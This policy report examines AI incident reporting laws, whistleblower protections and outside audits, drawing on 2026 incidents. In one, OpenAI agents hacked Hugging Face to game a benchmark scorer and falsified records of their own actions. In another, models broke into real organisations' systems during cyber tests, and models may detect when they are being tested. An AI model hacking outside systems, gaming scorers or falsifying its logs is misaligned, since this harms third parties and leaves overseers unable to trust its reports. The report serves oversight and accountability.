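On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

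A company can report only what it has noticed, so a monitoring duty would address the weakness that the Philadelphia case exposed. But OpenAI made its request two weeks before the wiki incident became public, and disclosure mattered more than monitoring in that incident.

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation and use. Such a framework is voluntary, but California could hold OpenAI to its promises if it included them in its official safety framework.

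On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November include widening incident reporting and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor's office justified them by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

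In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the demand was more political than legal, although companies that hope for government contracts may treat it much like a legal requirement.

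Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance with a far wider definition than California's. It covers any case in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and thereby compromises its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. It excludes cases where an attacker was the main cause, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. The visa applications appear to qualify, and the Hugging Face breach and the wiki incident probably would too.

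### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state blames the company's lack of safeguards. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

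Officials had already said that the breach did not require a report, so the case would have been hard to base on SB 53's reporting clause. The complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which have no threshold of 50 casualties.

Like the lawsuits over Vioxx and the GM ignition switch, California's case may force a company to produce records that no regulator has seen. But California could sue only because the breach was already public.

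### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI wants reporting systems to uncover more incidents and to ensure that other developers learn from them. It recommends that governments:

1. require developers to report near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
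5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours that encourage candid, early reports;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

The 2026 incidents support several of these. With better tracing, Hugging Face might have learned within hours whose agents it was fighting, and the wiki's moderator might have known whom to email. The researchers could reconstruct the wiki incident only because the site had kept its old edits. A developer with no duty to preserve logs could delete them before anyone asked for them. Wei and Heim (2026) also warn in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court.

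As written, California's law already covers internal use. An incident inside a company counts if it meets one of the four definitions, and the form includes a question about internal use. The larger gap is that the law requires somebody to be hurt, so extending the rules to training and evaluation would add little unless they also covered near misses.

METR has also proposed detailed investigations in which outside researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The researchers would try to find out what in the training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned fix would remove it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

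### Would near-miss reports be worth reading?

In most industries, near misses greatly outnumber accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A regulator that waits for injuries therefore misses most of the evidence. For catastrophic risks from AI, near misses may be the only evidence available before a catastrophe happens.

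Mandatory reporting could produce more reports than an agency can use, depending on how broadly the law defines a reportable event. Suppose ten developers each run 50 million agent tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 produces an event worth reporting. Five or six full-time staff could assess the resulting 5,000 reports if each took two hours. A looser definition that covered one task in 1,000 would produce 500,000 reports, and the important ones would probably go unread, as happened with complaints about the Chevrolet Cobalt.

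Much therefore depends on how a rule defines an incident. The July 2025 draft required a report whenever a model deceived its developer, which might cover every agent that falsely claimed to have finished a piece of code. The federal guidance is narrower, defining a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers could also group related events, so that 18,000 wiki posts would produce one report. Judging by NHTSA's experience with carmakers, reports are more likely to be useful if they describe individual events instead of giving totals.

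Cost is a weaker objection to reporting than to monitoring, because filling in a short form costs very little. OpenAI said that better security for training and evaluation had required "substantial engineering work", a meaningful amount of computing power and delays to its research. One business executive told *Fortune* that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb such costs, and that OpenAI's request could help it keep its lead. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report what it finds, but applying the most expensive monitoring rules only to the largest developers.

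Several governments may also want slightly different reports on the same event. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of California's if it is about as strict or stricter. A developer that opts into the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks the state law, even if the standard was only guidance.

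Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and say California will have to ensure that the government gets enough information about the serious ones. A wider definition of a reportable incident would at least let the state see whether this happens.

### Safe harbours and deterrence

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were missing. Engineers elsewhere could use these details to prevent another incident, but Hoefer observes that a prosecutor could also use them to show what the company knew. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from disclosure in court.

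The best-known model is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and they have revealed hazards that had not been found through any other source.

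American railways copied the idea with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. AI developers might behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes, but AI developers' staff have almost none. Removing names from reports would also protect AI developers less, because there are so few frontier developers that a rival could often guess which one had filed a report.

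Reducing penalties also has a drawback, because the threat of exposure can make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumers made 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints, on average, where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. These findings concern data breaches rather than AI incidents, but they suggest that mandatory reporting can do some good even if few people read the reports, and that companies will use gaps in definitions when they find them.

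Wei and Heim conclude that a single reporting system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, and that governments may need separate ones. For AI, developers could be required to report serious incidents to a regulator that can impose fines, while making protected reports of near misses to a body that cannot. The federal guidance could grow into the second system because it already gives developers a way to report to NIST, the federal standards institute, which does not regulate them.

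A safe harbour promising leniency would have made little difference in the wiki incident, because OpenAI faced no obvious fine over it. A definition that clearly covered the incident would have helped more. After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI came forward quickly and the state sued it within four months. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent with the FBI involved, but the lawsuit may discourage developers from reporting incidents that only they know about.

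A safe harbour broad enough to block the suit would have gone too far, because it would have protected OpenAI from responsibility for damage to other companies. A narrower one, modelled on aviation's, could stop the state from using the report itself as evidence. Prosecutors could still bring a case based on the victim's logs, and a company that hid an incident would get no protection.

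## What can whistleblowers in AI companies reveal?

People at OpenAI knew about the wiki incident for weeks before outside researchers published it. Any of them could have told a regulator or a reporter, but there is no sign that anyone did. Employees are often the only people who could contradict a developer's filings, and until recently American law gave most of them little protection if they did.

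### When a dangerous model breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. Such laws suited Dinesh Thakur's disclosures about Ranbaxy, because inventing drug data is a crime. They are a poor fit for AI, because an engineer who discovers that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent may have no violation to report. No general law forbids building such a model.

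Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated", according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Federal law has a suitable standard, but it covers only government employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has long protected reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a law. New York's general whistleblower law applies the same standard to private companies, and the state will rely on it for AI because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees but protects only reports of illegal acts.

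SB 53 fills part of the gap in California. It made some unsafe conduct illegal, so the older law now protects any employee who reports that a developer has broken its own framework or lied about catastrophic risk. It also added a clause for dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

### What the California clause protects

The new clause, which FindLaw reproduces, applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition unclear. It could include anyone who helps protect a model's weights from theft, or only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks. An engineer who sees a model behave dangerously while trying to make it run faster may not qualify. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered, although developers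 often hire them to test models.

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe", but not proof, that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. But catastrophic risk has the same high threshold as in the rest of the law, and the employee must judge whether the danger could reach it. Someone who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach might well have doubted that it would reach that threshold.

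The law protects disclosures to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager of the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not expressly protect telling a journalist or the public, even in an emergency. The Institute thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused in the report. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires the stricter standard of reasonable cause. The law also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report.

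An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can temporarily block the dismissal and make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The Institute expects that a whistleblower could also win damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts expensive litigation over which remedies are available.

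Protection from retaliation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. California allows employees to report dangers that break no law, but according to the Institute, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, are more hopeful about the Attorney General's office, which has said it is hiring an AI expert.

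### The amendments of September 2025

The clause was much broader until the last weeks of the legislative session. The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 had removed contractors, board members and most employees from it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper he could not recall why. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. Gandhi defended the result as a balance between those worries and public safety.

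SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs, and any employee who reports a violation of the law, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The newspaper understated this protection when it reported that, except where an employee predicts a catastrophe, the law protects warnings only after someone has been hurt. But the law doesn't protect reports of smaller dangers unless they involve a violation. According to the newspaper, federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard.

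### Illinois, Europe and Congress

| | California | Illinois | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Certain safety staff; all employees for violations of law | Certain staff; wider protection for reporting violations of the act | Employees, former employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others | Employees; also contractors in the version offered for the defence bill |
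| **What they can report** | Catastrophic danger or a violation | Grave danger or a violation | Breaches of EU law | Substantial and specific danger, or a violation |
| **Public disclosure** | Not expressly protected | Not among the listed protections | Protected in limited circumstances | Protection centres on reports to government and within the company |
| **Reward** | None | None in the official summary | None | None |

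Illinois largely follows California. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists an amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act, which prohibits retaliation against people who report violations of the new AI law in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the protections begin a year before companies must have a framework. Employees in Illinois will therefore at first have no state-required framework whose breach they could report.

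The EU directive covers many more people. It protects only reports of breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that ignored a serious danger could therefore be breaking the law, whereas in California it might not be. According to the summary in the European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), someone may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Commission's AI Office also runs an online tool that accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act.

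In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would apply the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies without California's threshold of 50 casualties. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into arbitration. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was still before Congress in early December.

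None of these measures pays whistleblowers, although the finance research found that money made people considerably more likely to expose fraud. Copying the SEC's rules would not help much in California, because the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. At the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, a whistleblower would receive $300,000 to $900,000 for exposing three violations with the maximum penalty, compared with €60 million to €180 million for a €600 million European fine. A reward programme for AI would therefore need either much larger penalties or another source of money.

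### What insiders have revealed since 2024

The best-documented revelation about an AI company is that in 2024 OpenAI expected departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing their shares. William Saunders, a former safety researcher there, told a Senate committee that they also had to keep the agreement secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. The company backed down after the press reported the terms. Saunders and Kokotajlo both signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024.

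Other disclosures that year also concerned OpenAI's behavior. Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of a safety team, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, though it was unclear what they were accused of leaking, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a similar dispute, in which a departing researcher claimed that OpenAI had suppressed economic research and the company denied it. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".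 Around the same time a researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, warning that it could be used to manipulate people.

Jacob Coxon had a much larger audience. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction, and said that people building the technology "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In October Coxon told New York City Council that companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers never gave them. The claim is serious coming from someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI researchers had made it publicly for years, and Coxon did not identify a particular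 model with a hidden ability.

Shortly afterwards it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been a contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported this within minutes. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

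Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as evidence that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than itself. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, and has campaigned for stronger protection. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers mishandled secrets or did their jobs too openly. Either way, California's clause does not cover disclosures to METR, which is a private organisation.

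### Why almost nobody has named a dangerous capability

These disclosures concern contracts, dismissals, product decisions or AI risk in general. None revealed to the public that a particular model had a dangerous capability its developer was hiding. The closest case may be the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was unusually deceptive, if the newspaper learned this from an employee.

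Perhaps employees have had little to reveal about capabilities. OpenAI itself announced that Astra had crossed its highest threshold for hacking, and developers publish many unfavourable test results. This explanation is less convincing for incidents, because employees did know things that the public didn't. OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki, and METR's report on 44 incidents relied on developers' unpublished information.

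Insiders may also have reported dangers in private. AIWI cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem internally. A warning that led a developer to fix a model would leave no public trace, and California keeps reports to the Attorney General out of public records. So the number of public revelations is a poor measure of how well reporting channels work.

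But confidentiality probably explains much of the pattern. Kokotajlo could describe an unfair contract without revealing anything about how OpenAI's models work. To prove that a model could design a pathogen, an employee would need test results that the company regards as trade secrets and that might help someone build a weapon. American law offers little protection for publishing such evidence, so a careful employee has good reason to speak publicly only in general terms.

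### Company speak-up policies

Most employees will raise a concern inside the company first, so the company's own whistleblowing rules matter. In July 2025 AIWI reported in *Call on AI Companies* that five of the six leading developers it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy only after the outcry over its exit agreements. None of the six published figures on how many reports they received or what happened to those reports.

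AIWI also interviewed current and former employees, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried. SB 53 has since addressed part of the problem by requiring developers to tell covered employees about their rights, through notices at work or in writing every year. It does not make companies publish their policies or the results.

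OpenAI revised its whistleblower policy in January 2026, shortly after SB 53 took effect, and in several ways the policy promises more than the law requires. It covers contractors as well as employees, and its definition of a safety concern includes any risk of harm to customers or society. Staff may go to Congress, a regulator or the Attorney General's hotline without telling the company first. They can also use an anonymous "Integrity Line", and OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify them.

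The policy is weaker on what happens after an employee raises a concern. OpenAI's compliance team investigates suspected misconduct, but it does not treat its review of a safety concern as a formal investigation. The team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to senior managers or a board committee. An employee who thinks those people are making a reckless decision may not be able to take the concern further. The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct. When OpenAI announced the policy, it said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

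### The price of speaking and the limits of what insiders know

An employee with $2 million in shares has more to lose than most whistleblowers. SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but the Public Press points out that the law doesn't mention the loss of equity. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only six people have seen a test result, a manager who learns that someone reported it can narrow the search to those six.

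Stronger protection also carries risks. A disgruntled employee could pass valuable methods to a competitor and claim to be warning the public, and an honest one could publish dangerous instructions by mistake. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, but argues that the federal bill would protect more people and more kinds of disclosure while still safeguarding that interest. Sending reports to a government body reduces both dangers, provided it can store them securely, because officials can learn that a model can help make a nerve agent without the instructions becoming public.

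Employees often know which tests their company skipped, cut short or ran badly. They can't report a danger that nobody has found, however well the law protects them, but they can reveal that a risk is unexamined, even when they can't say how serious it is. For example, an employee could have told the Attorney General in a single message whether OpenAI had assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control. If it had not, and the employee reasonably believed that this violated SB 53, California law would have protected the message whatever the employee's job.

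## What does third-party access reveal?

If an employee reports that a developer skipped a test, an outsider with enough access can run it and find out what the developer missed. What the outsider can learn depends on how much access the developer allows or the law requires.

### Four kinds of access

Anyone with an account can test a released model through its public interface, with the developer's filters in place. These testers can find dangers that a customer might run into, but they cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. When a model refuses a dangerous request, they may struggle to tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter is hiding it.

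Deeper testing, often before release, removes much of that doubt because the developer lets evaluators switch the filters off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in this way. It gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A test meant to measure the model's ability had therefore also revealed a problem with its behaviour. The institute published these results in August 2026.

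Evaluators can also inspect a developer's records and interview its staff, which shows them what the company already knows and how it reached its conclusions. METR learned of many of its 44 cases of misbehaving agents through a pilot of this kind, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In a compliance audit, an outsider compares what a company did with what the law or the company's own framework required. The auditor may read many of the same records, but could finish the audit without using the model.

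### How much an evaluator can rule out

A clean report means little unless readers know how thoroughly the evaluators looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that thoroughness. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they can find | What they may miss |
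|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Careless testing; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
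| **AAL-3, high** | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, computing hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

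Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of that year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. Several contributors work for organisations, such as METR, that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But the group acknowledges the limits of the lower levels, including that an AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust.

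They also warn against judging a company by its best-known model. A developer may have dozens of others, including research prototypes and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype, so even a fully accurate audit limited to OpenAI's public models could have missed it.

Cost is a poor reason for a large developer to refuse an audit. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the American state laws class as a large frontier developer.

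### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what its agents had done. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its analysis.

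OpenAI decided what the researchers would examine. The review covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the final week. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another breach. It could also redact any non-public information from the report, though it had agreed in advance that the researchers could describe the terms they worked under. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

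The original plan was a single two-day visit. After the researchers asked how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have had to rely on a much less complete sample that the company had chosen.

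OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents used an improvised message board. The researchers found about 1,200 agents on it, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the hacking benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most accounts had said the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's answers, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce those answers. This matters because a developer that believed the earlier accounts might respond by guarding its answers more carefully.

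The most important finding for transparency law may be that agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. But incident reports and audits both depend on logs, and an auditor who assumes that only people falsify records could be misled even if no one at the company lied.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the independent firms' 91 pages with the 37-page report OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The firms could not check this account because OpenAI's investigation was outside their scope. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

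The researchers had their own reservations. The three of them did not have time to read so many long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR acknowledged that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

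### Inside Anthropic's private reports

METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of what a company leaves out, because METR could compare public documents with private ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

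The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for agreeing weakens each time the models improve, so agreement on these grounds will not last.

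The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learned that the public evidence was too favourable, but they could not see the examples or judge by how much.

In November METR published the results of a much longer stay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a speedup that could leave less time to make each new model safe. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,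 but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Here, too, the public and private versions of the risk report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version added that it was "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded 2. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was compatible with those figures but conveyed more certainty than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

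METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case so far of an outside evaluator revealing something about risk that a developer had kept out of its public report. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove information that could help competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

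Earlier reviews had found more ordinary faults. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, but found the evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but warned that the alignment results behind it could be less reliable if the model detected that it was being tested. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which a document review could not have revealed because they had not yet been documented.

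Preparing to share records with outsiders can also lead a company to find problems itself. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, in that set. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

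### Can a compliance audit find an unknown danger?

The annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 has a narrower purpose, which is to judge whether a large developer has complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The developer must retain an outside auditor, so it chooses and pays the people who check it. The auditors can read unredacted documents, and the public sees a redacted copy of the result.

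The company in the earlier example tests whether its model can help with pathogens or attacks on office networks, but never whether it can help attack the control software of water-treatment plants. If the company promises only the first two tests in its framework, the auditor will find both and report that it complied. Even a skilled auditor would have no reason to ask about water-treatment plants, because the task is only to check whether the company did what it promised.

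The audit should be better at revealing withheld risks. An auditor will probably look at a test's records to confirm that it took place, and may find a result much worse than the one in the published summary. An auditor could also check whether OpenAI ever assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, which would settle the kind of question the Midas Project raised about the model. The audit would probably miss a masked risk, because a reassuring result from a properly conducted test would look the same whether or not the model had recognised the test.

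In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that checking companies' claims is the wrong priority for now. Developers' statements about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate as scientists would, by forming their own hypotheses about what might be dangerous, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy safeguards that work, and readers could tell whether an evaluator was careful or just friendly to the developer.

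The drawback of an open-ended investigation for a regulator is that nobody can fail it, whereas a compliance audit can establish a violation that leads to a penalty. A law could combine the two by reserving part of the auditor's time for tests the auditor chooses. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to be able to set their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for polluters

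Even a well-designed audit is of little use if the auditor has reason to please the company. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 factories.

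About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the usual system, in which each chose and paid its own auditor. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. The auditors knew this would happen, but not where.
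- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings sat just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people, because auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one.

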